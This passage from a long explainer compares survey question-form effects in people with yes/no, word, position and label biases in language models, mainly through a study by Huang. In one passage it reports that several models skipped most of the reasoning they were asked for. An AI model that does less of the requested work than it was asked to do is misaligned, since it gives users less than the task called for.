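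Offering a middle option also raised the share of neutral answers, by 10 to 20 points in Presser and Schuman's experiments and by 15 to 49 points in another series. Presser and Schuman found that the extra neutral answers came proportionately from both sides, which left the balance of opinion unchanged. In two of the three comparable experiments in the other series, the balance changed. Forcing people to take a side can therefore change which side appears to be ahead. Some people choose the middle option to avoid admitting that they don't know, so a neutral answer doesn't always reflect a neutral opinion.

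Even a list with no obvious gap can steer people. Schuman and Presser asked what people most wanted in a job. Given a list of five things, 59.1% chose important work that brings a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3% gave an answer like the first and 1.8% gave one like the second. Nearly 60% named something that wasn't on the list, such as pleasant work. The researchers then rebuilt the list from these replies, but it still covered only 58% of the answers people gave in their own words. However, Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than free answers do, perhaps because it reminds them of things they care about but wouldn't have thought to mention.

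### Answering to save effort

The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed in 1991 that many of these effects share a cause. To answer an opinion question well, a person has to interpret it, search memory for relevant thoughts, combine them into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. Doing this dozens of times for a stranger is tiring. Krosnick argued that people often satisfice, which means settling for a good enough answer. They may think briefly and take the first acceptable option, or skip thinking and choose something safe, such as "don't know".

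Krosnick's theory predicts that people will satisfice more when a question is hard, when they find this kind of thinking difficult, and when they have little motivation. It also suggests that offering "don't know" may tempt people who have an opinion but would rather not work it out. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues reported that "no opinion" was chosen more often by people with less education and more often late in an interview. Leaving out the option didn't make answers less consistent over time.

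That finding doesn't settle whether surveys should offer a "don't know" option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) describes a preregistered online experiment in the United States in which offering the option affected estimates of public opinion. Both results can be true, since people who choose "don't know" may hold different views from everyone else and still give consistent answers when the option isn't offered.

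If lack of effort causes errors, encouraging people to try harder should reduce them. Charles Cannell and colleagues asked people to promise careful answers, told them to take their time and search their memory, and gave feedback such as "You answered that quickly". In a small study of media use, 86% of these people reported watching television the day before, compared with 66% of a control group. But 38% reported reading the editorial page, compared with 55% of controls. The treatment probably made answers more accurate, assuming people underreport television and exaggerate their reading. It didn't simply make people report more of everything, because fewer reported reading the editorial page. Kalton and Schuman wanted future experiments to check this kind of result against outside records.

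### Agreeing with opposite statements

Agreement bias, also called acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser tested it with the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and with the reverse statement. If the wording made no difference, the share agreeing with the first would equal the share disagreeing with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

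In the survey, 59.6% agree with the first statement. If everyone either agrees or disagrees, 56.8% agree with the second, so at least 16.4% would agree with both if asked both. This is an example of the coherence check described earlier. The contradiction may come from politeness, or from satisficing, since people may think of reasons to agree before reasons to object.

The order of the options usually matters less. People reading a written list slightly favor the first option. The evidence for lists read aloud is mixed. Some early experiments found a preference for the last option, while a later series found at most a preference of about two points for the first. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues argued that the direction depends on how people take in the list, because readers start thinking at the top and listeners remember the end best.

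An earlier question can have a far larger effect. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The first question reminded them of fairness between the two countries, which they might not otherwise have considered.

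### Thoughts before and after the answer

Zaller and Feldman used results like this to argue that most people don't have a fixed opinion for the survey to find. Instead, they have a mixture of considerations, or reasons for favoring one side or the other. Their theory has three assumptions:

- most people hold opposing considerations on most issues
- they answer by averaging the ones that come to mind at that moment
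- which ones come to mind is partly random, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

In one study, a teacher strongly favored more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview.

In their own example, 80% of a person's considerations favor the liberal side of an issue. If she answers according to the first one that comes to mind, she gives the liberal answer with probability $p=0.8$. The chance that two interviews produce the same answer is

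$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68$$

Extending the example, suppose she recalls three considerations and goes with the majority. The chance of a liberal answer becomes

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.896$$

Two interviews would now agree about 81% of the time, so the theory predicts that people who think more before answering will give more consistent answers.

Zaller and Feldman compared answering before and after reflection in the 1987 pilot of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June, asking about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the people, chosen at random, answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The others discussed what came to mind about each side of the question before answering. This is the closest human parallel to comparing answer-first and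 reasoning-first prompts.

The table shows how strongly people's answers in May correlated with their answers in June. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in the pattern of answers, and 0 would mean no linear relation. In each cell, the first number is for people who answered before discussing the question, and the second is for people who discussed it first.

| Political awareness | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
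|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.79, 0.53 |
| Middle | 0.64, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.51 |
| High | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.86 |

People who thought first gave less stable answers in eight of the nine comparisons, the opposite of the prediction. But each figure comes from only 29 to 62 people, and by the standard test for comparing two correlations, only two of the differences are clearly larger than expected by chance. Both concern aid to Black Americans, among people with low or middling awareness.

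The two versions also differed in that only the answer-first version let people say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware people, 38% gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% in the other. Many people with weak opinions had therefore dropped out of the answer-first group, which would make the remaining answers look steadier. This flaw could explain the whole reversal.

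Another test gave the theory some support. Among the most politically aware 40%, a person's general ideology predicted their answers twice as strongly when they discussed the question first. The dropouts would have pushed this result the other way, so it is more likely to be real. The least aware 40% showed no such gain. Zaller and Feldman list the prediction that careful thought makes answers more reliable as "Not confirmed".

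The timing also changed how well people's remarks matched their answers. The correlation averaged about 0.70 when the remarks came after the answer and 0.40 when they came before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this difference to coding errors, because it is easier to tell which side a remark supports when the speaker has just taken that side. The prompts probably contributed too, since people who spoke first had to comment on both sides of the issue, while the others only had to recall what they had been thinking. But rationalization would also produce this result, because people who have just given an answer may mention only the thoughts that fit it.

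A close match between the reasons and the answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasons led to the answer. This also applies to Samway and colleagues' trolley experiment, although the reasons there matched the choices better when they were given before the choices.

People who answer first have also had time to think silently, if only for a second or two. In that respect they are more like a reasoning model that works in private before a visible "yes" than a conventional model that has to begin its reply with one. The human experiment compares brief silent thought with longer spoken thought, and has no condition in which people answer before thinking.

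### Justifying a view already stated

In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people to write down their thoughts and positions on several controversial issues. Only some of the participants expected to justify their positions to another person. Some recorded their thoughts before committing to a position, and others afterward.

People who expected to justify their views thought in more complex ways and considered objections in advance if they had not yet committed themselves and didn't know what their listener believed. If they had already stated a position, expecting to justify it made them spend more effort defending it, which the researchers called defensive bolstering. Asking for reasons could therefore make people more self-critical before they committed to a position and more one-sided afterward.

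This looks much like a model defending an opening "yes", and it is the best human evidence for asking for reasons first. But in the same experiment, asking for reasons first didn't help when uncommitted people knew what the listener believed. They tended to shift toward that view, which is easier than thinking the matter through. Reasons given first can still support a conclusion that somebody else supplied, as happened when a hint in the prompt biased the models in Mirtaheri and Belkin's study.

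### When analyzing reasons makes a judgment worse

The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that thinking about reasons can make a judgment worse even when the thinking comes first. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had college students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.11.

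Experts may not be the right standard for what a student enjoys. Other studies by Wilson's group avoided this problem by comparing people's stated attitudes with their later behavior. According to Zaller and Feldman's summary, attitudes consistently predicted behavior less well when people had been asked to explain them, especially among people who knew little about the subject.

Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, and underweight feelings that are harder to describe. In the earlier example, 80% of the woman's considerations are liberal. Suppose that only 40% of the ones she can easily express are. If she answers from one of these, she gives the liberal answer 40% of the time. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, the figure falls to

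$$0.4^3+3(0.4)^2(0.6)=0.352$$

More thought now takes her further from her overall leaning, because averaging more considerations reduces random variation but can't correct for a biased sample.

Zaller and Feldman suggest that this may be why their least aware participants didn't benefit from thinking first, though they acknowledge that the difference in dropouts could also explain it. They still think a better-designed way of getting people to think might make answers more reliable. They disagree with Wilson mainly about which thoughts come to mind when people are asked to think first. Careful thinking should help with a problem made up of facts and steps, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether you like a jam.

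A moral verdict can involve both. It is unclear what in a model would correspond to an unexpressed feeling. The nearest candidate is whatever the network has learned that affects an immediate answer but doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Since immediate answers can also reflect prejudice, Wilson's result doesn't show that a model's first answer is better.

### The same tests on language models

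*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether models react to question form as people do. The study took questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and changed them in five ways known to affect people's answers. The changes tested agreement bias, the order of the options, "don't know" options, middle options, and the difference between not allowing something and forbidding it.

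The researchers also made three changes that shouldn't affect people's answers: occasional typos, swapped letters within words, and words with all their middle letters scrambled. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each question 50 times by choosing a lettered option.

No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and every model reacted to some of the harmless ones. Even the most humanlike model, the largest base version of Llama 2, changed its answers significantly in response to misspellings on three of the five sets of questions. A model that appears to show a human bias may therefore just be sensitive to any change in the text, which a test of only the five survey changes would not reveal.

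Developers turn a basic model into a chat model partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the basic versions to the survey changes, but more to the misspellings. Where a misspelling significantly affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

The comparison with people has some weak points. Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people, but compared the models with trends from earlier research. Their evidence that scrambled letters are harmless comes from research on word recognition, which doesn't show that survey answers stay the same. Some of the question pairs also differed in more than one way. For example, a question about whether the country had become more united or more divided was changed to "Wouldn't you agree"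 that it was more united, with "yes" and "no" as the options. A shift toward "yes" could come from agreement bias, the leading wording, or a preference for the word itself.

These models are also old, and newer studies have mostly tested a wider range of prompt changes. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models two-option scenarios about cultural values. Changing the topic, the model's assigned role, the language or the randomness setting could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

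Survey analysts have long made a similar assumption. They distrust the exact percentage who favor a policy, but expect the difference between, say, younger and older people to stay about the same when the question form changes. Schuman and Presser call this assumption form-resistant correlation. Kalton and Schuman found it often reasonable but not always true. In the job survey, men valued pay and advancement more than women did when choosing from a list, but not when answering in their own words.

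The assumption can fail for models too. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compared three small models using lists of options, agreement scales and free text, and changing the format reversed some rankings. In one example, a girl finds a math class too easy while a boy fears failing it, and the question is who is bad at math. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list but answered "The boy" in free text. On a scale from 1 to 5, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at math.

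Didenko and colleagues kept the two-option format throughout, which probably explains why their rankings were more stable. They also cite a test called STONIC, which ranked models' values by their scores on a standard human values questionnaire and by their free-text replies. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04. A questionnaire that works for people may still measure something in a model, but there is little reason to expect the result to predict what the model will write elsewhere.

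### Similar patterns with different causes

Even when a model shows a human response pattern, the cause may be different. A person may agree with a statement to be polite, choose the middle option to hide ignorance, or say "don't know" because the interview has gone on too long. A model doesn't get tired or have a reputation to protect. If a tester starts a new session for each question, the model is in the same state for the thousandth question as it was for the first.

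Training could still produce answers similar to people's. Models learn from text written by people who agree politely and avoid admitting ignorance, and chat training rewards replies that people like. Either could teach a model to answer as people do without having their motives. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* therefore warns against treating similar answers as evidence of a shared process.

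People reading a list of options tend to favor the first, but Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to favor the last. The models also received the list as text, so the explanation for how people respond to written lists can't account for this result. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which 43 models leaned toward the letter "A" even when the options appeared in random order. After the researchers corrected for order and labels, the models' survey answers came close to random choice. A tester who always printed "agree" as option A could easily mistake this label bias for agreement bias.

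The conditions that make an effect stronger give better evidence about its causes. Earlier studies found that changes in a question sway people more when they are less sure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same relation in models, treating a model as unsure when its 50 answers to a question were spread across the options. In seven of the nine models, uncertainty had no detectable relation to how much the answers shifted, and in the other two the relation was weak.

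Satisficing can be tested in a similar way. Models vary in how much they reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its reasoning on nearly all of Huang's moral dilemmas. This resembles a person answering quickly to save effort, though the more likely cause is training that discourages using tokens on questions that look easy. If too little reasoning produces the survey effects, they should shrink when a model has to reason for longer. In a brief test, Tjuatja and colleagues let their models explain their reasoning before answering and found minimal changes, but none of those was a reasoning model.

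## What a yes or a no measures besides the judgment

People in surveys sometimes agree with two opposite statements. Some language models may instead reject both. A model may say no when asked whether it approves of an act, and no again when asked in a new session whether it opposes the same act.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

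Omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because saying no to "Should I report my colleague?" also means doing nothing. The researchers reworded the questions so that yes and no swapped meanings, and gave both versions to the models and to 474 people. Unlike the people, most of the models still leaned toward "no", so the wording could reverse their advice.

The same thing happened with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also say no when asked whether to stay. On the Reddit conflicts, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

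Developers may have introduced this lean by accident. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. They found both biases in the chat version but neither in the basic version or in Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. But *RBCorr* (2026), which reports a moderate lean toward "no" in all its models on yes/no questions, found that chat training generally made a model's answers more balanced. Both results could be right if chat training weakens a general tendency to say "no" but makes models more reluctant to endorse anything in a moral dilemma.

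Other studies also find a lean toward "no", though not everywhere. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. When English questions offered yes and no instead of the letters A and B, the number of negative answers rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that every combination of model and language leaned toward "no" when the question was plain, but phrasing the question negatively reversed the lean in 19 of 48 combinations. On the logic questions of *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no".

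### Separating the stance from the pull

All these results come from comparing one wording with another. The comparisons show that something besides the judgment affects the answer, but not whether the model is biased toward a kind of verdict, a particular word or a position in the list. Huang designed a set of questions to distinguish these three biases.

Huang used 20 established moral dilemmas. In each, one of two courses of action produces the better result on a simple count of costs and benefits, and the other follows a moral rule. The questions come in pairs that differ by only one word, such as "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" the cost-benefit course.

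Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model backs this course when "yes" is the answer that backs it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" is the answer that backs it. Huang then calculates

$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

The first number, $z$, estimates the model's stance, and $b$ measures the pull of the word. Both run from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" in 90% of runs and no to "Do you oppose?" in 50%. Then $p_+$ is 0.9 and $p_-$ is 0.5, so the stance and the pull are both 0.4. The model backs the course 70% of the time across the two questions, but it is 40 percentage points more likely to do so when that means saying "yes".

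A model that says no to everything has $p_+=0$ and $p_-=1$, so its stance is 0 and its pull is −1. In this extreme case, the stance of 0 doesn't mean that the model is neutral, because the pull toward "no" determines every answer and the answers don't measure its judgment.

### Word, position and verdict

The pull $b$ can still come from the word "no" or from its place at the end of the list. To separate these, Huang asked every pair again with the options printed as "no or yes". If $d_1$ is the pull when "yes" comes first and $d_2$ the pull when "no" comes first, then

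$$\text{word}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, $d_1$ was −0.91 and $d_2$ about −0.48. The word effect is therefore −0.70, a strong pull toward "no", and the position effect is −0.21, a weaker pull toward whichever option comes last. The two effects added up when "no" was last and partly canceled when "yes" was last.

This still leaves the words "yes" and "no" tied to the verdicts they express. Huang separated word from verdict by having the model answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each question has eight versions, which cover every combination of wording (approve or oppose), letter meaning, and printed order. A model that prefers affirmative verdicts will tend to choose whichever letter means yes, whether the question is about approving or opposing.

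Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the summer of 2026, covering 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows five of the models with reasoning off. The apparent bias, which is what an ordinary comparison of "approve" with "oppose" would show, equals the word effect plus the position effect. The last column comes from the test with letters.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
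|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The largest apparent biases came from the answer word and its position. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to reject almost everything, but it showed no clear bias toward the negative verdict when letters replaced the words.

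This also helps answer an objection to the whole test, which is that someone undecided about an act can truthfully say no both when asked if they approve of it and when asked if they oppose it. If indecision explained Sonnet 4.5's answers, the model should also have chosen the letter that meant no. Huang adds that GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on about as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5 but had almost no word effect.

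The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable than they look, because many of its replies couldn't be read as a valid answer. When "yes" came first, at least 96% of its yes/no replies were readable. When "no" came first, the share fell to 74% for "approve" and 56% for "oppose", and separating the effect of the word from the effect of its position depends on those replies. The letter result covers only 11 dilemmas. With the numerals 1 and 2, Sonnet 4.5 did show a small preference for the negative verdict (−0.13).

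Models can also favor an option because of the letter that labels it. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 had a pull of 0.32 toward "B", but almost no preference between 1 and 2. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could change models' moral judgments. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgments, which relied on a single way of presenting the options, can't be upheld.

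### A bias that a balanced test would miss

GPT-5.6 Luna favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 with letters (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), and also favored it with numerals, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words. An ordinary test would miss this preference, because the model's apparent bias is only −0.08 and could be chance. Sonnet 5's preference is less consistent: it was about the same with numerals as with letters, but slightly negative with plus and minus signs.

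Huang concludes that a balanced yes/no test can hide a large preference for affirmative verdicts. But every "yes" is an affirmative verdict, so that preference should also raise the word effect, unless an equally strong preference for the word "no" cancels it. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, Luna still favored the affirmative verdict but had almost no preference for either word. This is some evidence against cancellation, although English words may behave differently. Translating a verdict into a letter or symbol may instead create the preference.

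The effect also depends on how the question is worded. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell to 0.13 with letters and 0.07 with numerals, neither clearly different from zero, while a pull of 0.29 toward the word "no" appeared. The 0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers questions about approving and opposing, and may not apply to other yes/no questions. By contrast, the apparent biases of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 grew slightly under the new wording, to −0.94 and −0.96.

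Huang found at least one effect distinguishable from zero in each of the 23 combinations of model and setting. Correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out effects of 0.05 or less reduces that to 20 combinations. The main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, so the large number of trials doesn't make the results more general. It excludes two others, about a vet, that some models refused to answer. The dilemmas are also familiar, so the models may have seen them in training.

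### Why the bias is largest near indifference

To find out when the format matters most, Huang measured each model's stance without using yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and which of the two courses they rated. The stance $\theta$ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus the average rating of the other, with all ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

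Results from rating scales also varied from one version to another. They typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and setting, while the yes/no effects reached 0.9. Switching from a 10-point to a 100-point scale made little difference. Much more of the variation came from whether the question was about what was acceptable, what was right or what someone should do.

Huang then described a model's answers with a logistic curve, which turns a stance into a probability:

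$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

Here $m$ is how far the format shifts the stance, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course to backing it. When $s$ is small, even a slight leaning produces a nearly certain answer.

As an invented example, let $m$ and $s$ both be 0.2. If the model is undecided, with $\theta=0$, it backs the course 73% of the time in one version and 27% in the other, a pull of 0.46. If it strongly favors the course, with $\theta=0.8$, the figures are 99% and 95%, a pull of 0.04. The format shifts the stance by the same amount in both cases, but it has a large effect on the answer only when the two sides are nearly balanced.

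In Huang's data, changing the question affects a model's answer most when the opinion behind the answer is weak, as it does with people. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such relation in most of the older models they tested, but they measured a model's uncertainty by how much its repeated answers varied, not by a separate rating.

A low average bias can therefore mean that a model resists the format, or only that the questions were easy for it. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was near indifference on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had almost no word or position effect, which is fairly good evidence that it resists the format. Gemini 3 Flash also had an average bias close to zero, but it was near indifference on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests that the wording could sway it on questions where it is nearer indifference.

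If $m$ and $s$ describe the model and not just the set of questions, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this with Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before looking at any yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49, while the predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32. These averages are close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, assuming that the old average still applied would have been more accurate.

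### What reasoning removed and what it left

Turning reasoning on, or up to its highest tested setting, changed some effects much more than others.

| Model | Effect | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparent bias | −0.74 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Apparent bias | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Position | −0.13 | −0.02 |
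| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Word | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Apparent bias | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Affirmative verdict | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Apparent bias | +0.01 | +0.11 |

The fitted curves suggest one reason why reasoning helps. With reasoning, the size of Haiku 4.5's $m$ fell from 0.42 to 0.17, and its $s$ fell from 0.38 to 0.14. The pull at exact indifference depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$, which barely changed, so the word still shifts the answer by about 50 points there. But at a stance of 0.3, the predicted pull falls from about 0.45 to 0.25. Reasoning seems to have left Haiku as easy to sway on the closest questions but made it harder to sway on the rest. The fit with reasoning is less reliable than the one without, because many of the answers were nearly unanimous.

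It is less clear why Sonnet 4.6 lost its position effect but kept its word effect. Perhaps reasoning can justify saying no to both questions, since a model may conclude that it neither approves nor opposes, but can't justify choosing an option because it comes last in a list. Huang didn't test this.

The comparison for Sonnet 4.6 also has a practical flaw, because the runs with maximum reasoning took place about two weeks after the others. Huang found that this model's behavior had changed between June and August under the same name. One measure of its position effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the difference between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273.

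Like Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Luna skipped most of the reasoning they were asked for. Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens of its 8,000-token reasoning budget, and Luna used none on about 60% of calls at the low setting.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

If answering with a yes, a no or a letter distorts the judgment, a tester can leave them out. Huang told the models to state in their own words the single course they would take, without using any of these. A second model, which was not asked to judge the dilemma itself, then read each reply and recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment.

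Two transcribing models from different companies separately recorded the decision, if any, in each of about 23,000 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies. In all 159 disagreements, one model recorded a decision and the other recorded none. Reversing the order in which the transcriber saw the two possible courses of action changed none of the recorded decisions.

Both transcribers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, which is also evidence against the idea that models say no to both questions because they have no view. By comparison, 21% of the free-form replies about Reddit disputes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study gave no verdict. Huang's models were told to decide, and the transcribers had only two courses of action to choose from, so the method may work less well when there are more possible verdicts or the model can give advice instead.

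Agreement between transcribers doesn't prove they are right, since two models can misread a reply in the same way. Huang checked 120 of the hardest cases by hand without seeing the models' labels. When Huang and a model both found a decision, they almost always agreed on what it was. They agreed less often on whether there was a decision at all, 88% of the time for one transcriber and 78% for the other.

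Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions also correlated well with the ratings (typically 0.87), and equally well with the stance $z$ from the yes/no questions. Balancing the format may therefore be enough for a tester who only wants to rank dilemmas by how strongly a model favors each course. But the correlation would be the same if one method gave uniformly more negative answers, so it can't show that the methods agree on how often a model approves.

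### Yes or no against a scale

The overall level of approval did depend on the format in an earlier study. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models either rated their support from 0 to 10 or gave one of two answers. To compare the formats, they counted any rating above 5 as support.

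| Format | Share in support |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" means support | 60.7% |
| 1 means support, 0 means oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 means support, 1 means oppose | 58.7% |

The same calculation for the pair with numerals, where $p_+=0.657$ and $p_-=0.587$, gives a pull of 0.07 toward the numeral 1 and a stance of 0.24. Converting the share from the ratings into a stance in the same way gives 0.49, so balancing the labels doesn't close the gap between ratings and two-way answers.

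Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 213 news headlines, asking models whether each was positive or negative. The models judged 39.9% positive when they gave ratings, but only 24.6% when they answered with the letters K and L, whose meanings the researchers swapped halfway through. The researchers conclude that a choice between two answers makes models more negative.

The yes/no results for the headlines complicate this conclusion. When asked whether each headline was positive, the models classified 23.2% as positive. When asked whether each was negative, they still tended to answer "no", so 59.3% counted as positive. The average is 41%, close to the result from the ratings. So the models lean strongly toward the word "no" on the headlines, but whether a two-way choice also makes their judgments more negative depends on which two-way choice one uses as the standard.

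People may differ from models here too. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of households in Honduras in which people were 13% more likely to say yes with only two options than with a scale. The models were also answering as survey respondents with assigned ages, incomes and politics, and may answer differently without those roles.

The gap for the value statements doesn't have to be a contradiction. Counting every rating above 5 as support assumes that a model should switch from no to yes at that point, but a model could reasonably rate a proposal 6 and decline to endorse it. Models may also be generous with ratings. Suppose one gives 7 to the statement that a tax should rise and 6 to the statement that it should fall. Both ratings would count as support in this study, but Huang's $\theta$, which is based on the difference between them, would put the model's stance at only 0.1. Lu and colleagues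 didn't ask for ratings of opposite statements, so their results can't show whether the two-way answers were too negative or the ratings too generous.

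## Preferences and opinions when "neither" is not an option

A rating of 6 out of 10 shows that a model's support is lukewarm. When the model can only answer "A" or "B", lukewarm support can look the same as firm conviction or no view at all.

### Four states behind one letter

Suppose a tester asks a model whether it would rather edit a novel or tutor a student, and the model answers "A". At least four different states of the model could produce that answer.

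| State | A reply that would express it | Likely effect of slightly improving B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for A | "A, but only just" | may change the choice to B |
| Indifference | "They're equal" | B becomes the choice |
| No settled preference | "I can't rank them" | often none |
| Unwillingness to say | "I'd rather not answer" | none |

The last column relies on what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. If two jobs are exactly equally good for a person, an extra \$10 a year for one should make her prefer it. If she is still torn after the raise, she wasn't indifferent. One job may offer security and the other freedom, and she may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

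*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from internal conflict using a mathematical model in which a person has several priorities, each with its own ranking of the options. If a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, most people are indifferent because none of their priorities bears on the choice. If it will hit either their mother or 1,000 other people, strong priorities conflict. Standard methods of learning preferences from comparisons can't distinguish the two cases because they give each option a single score and treat hesitation as random noise. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their preferences.

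Some priorities can't show up in a single comparison. Someone who doesn't want harm to fall disproportionately on one group can't say whom to spare in one case without knowing what happens in the others. If she has to choose anyway, her answers may look inconsistent even though her priority is clear.

A model with no preferences can still produce a complete ranking. In this invented example, a coin decides all six comparisons between four values.

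| Value | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | care, privacy, fairness | 3 |
| Care | privacy, fairness | 2 |
| Privacy | fairness | 1 |
| Fairness | nothing | 0 |

The ranking has no ties or contradictions, but this can easily happen by chance. Six coin flips have 64 possible outcomes, and 24 of them (37.5%) give a consistent ranking. With many more values, random choices would almost certainly contradict each other, but counting wins would still put the values in some order.

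Repeating the comparisons would normally show that the answers are arbitrary, because a second round would probably produce a different ranking. But many testers set the model's randomness to zero, so it tends to give the same arbitrary answers again, and the repeats add little new information.

### The Political Compass Test, forced and unforced

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People can agree or disagree with each, strongly or not, but the test has no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

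Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier articles that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. They then gave the test to ten models, all now old, without that pressure. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never picked an answer. The model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the propositions.

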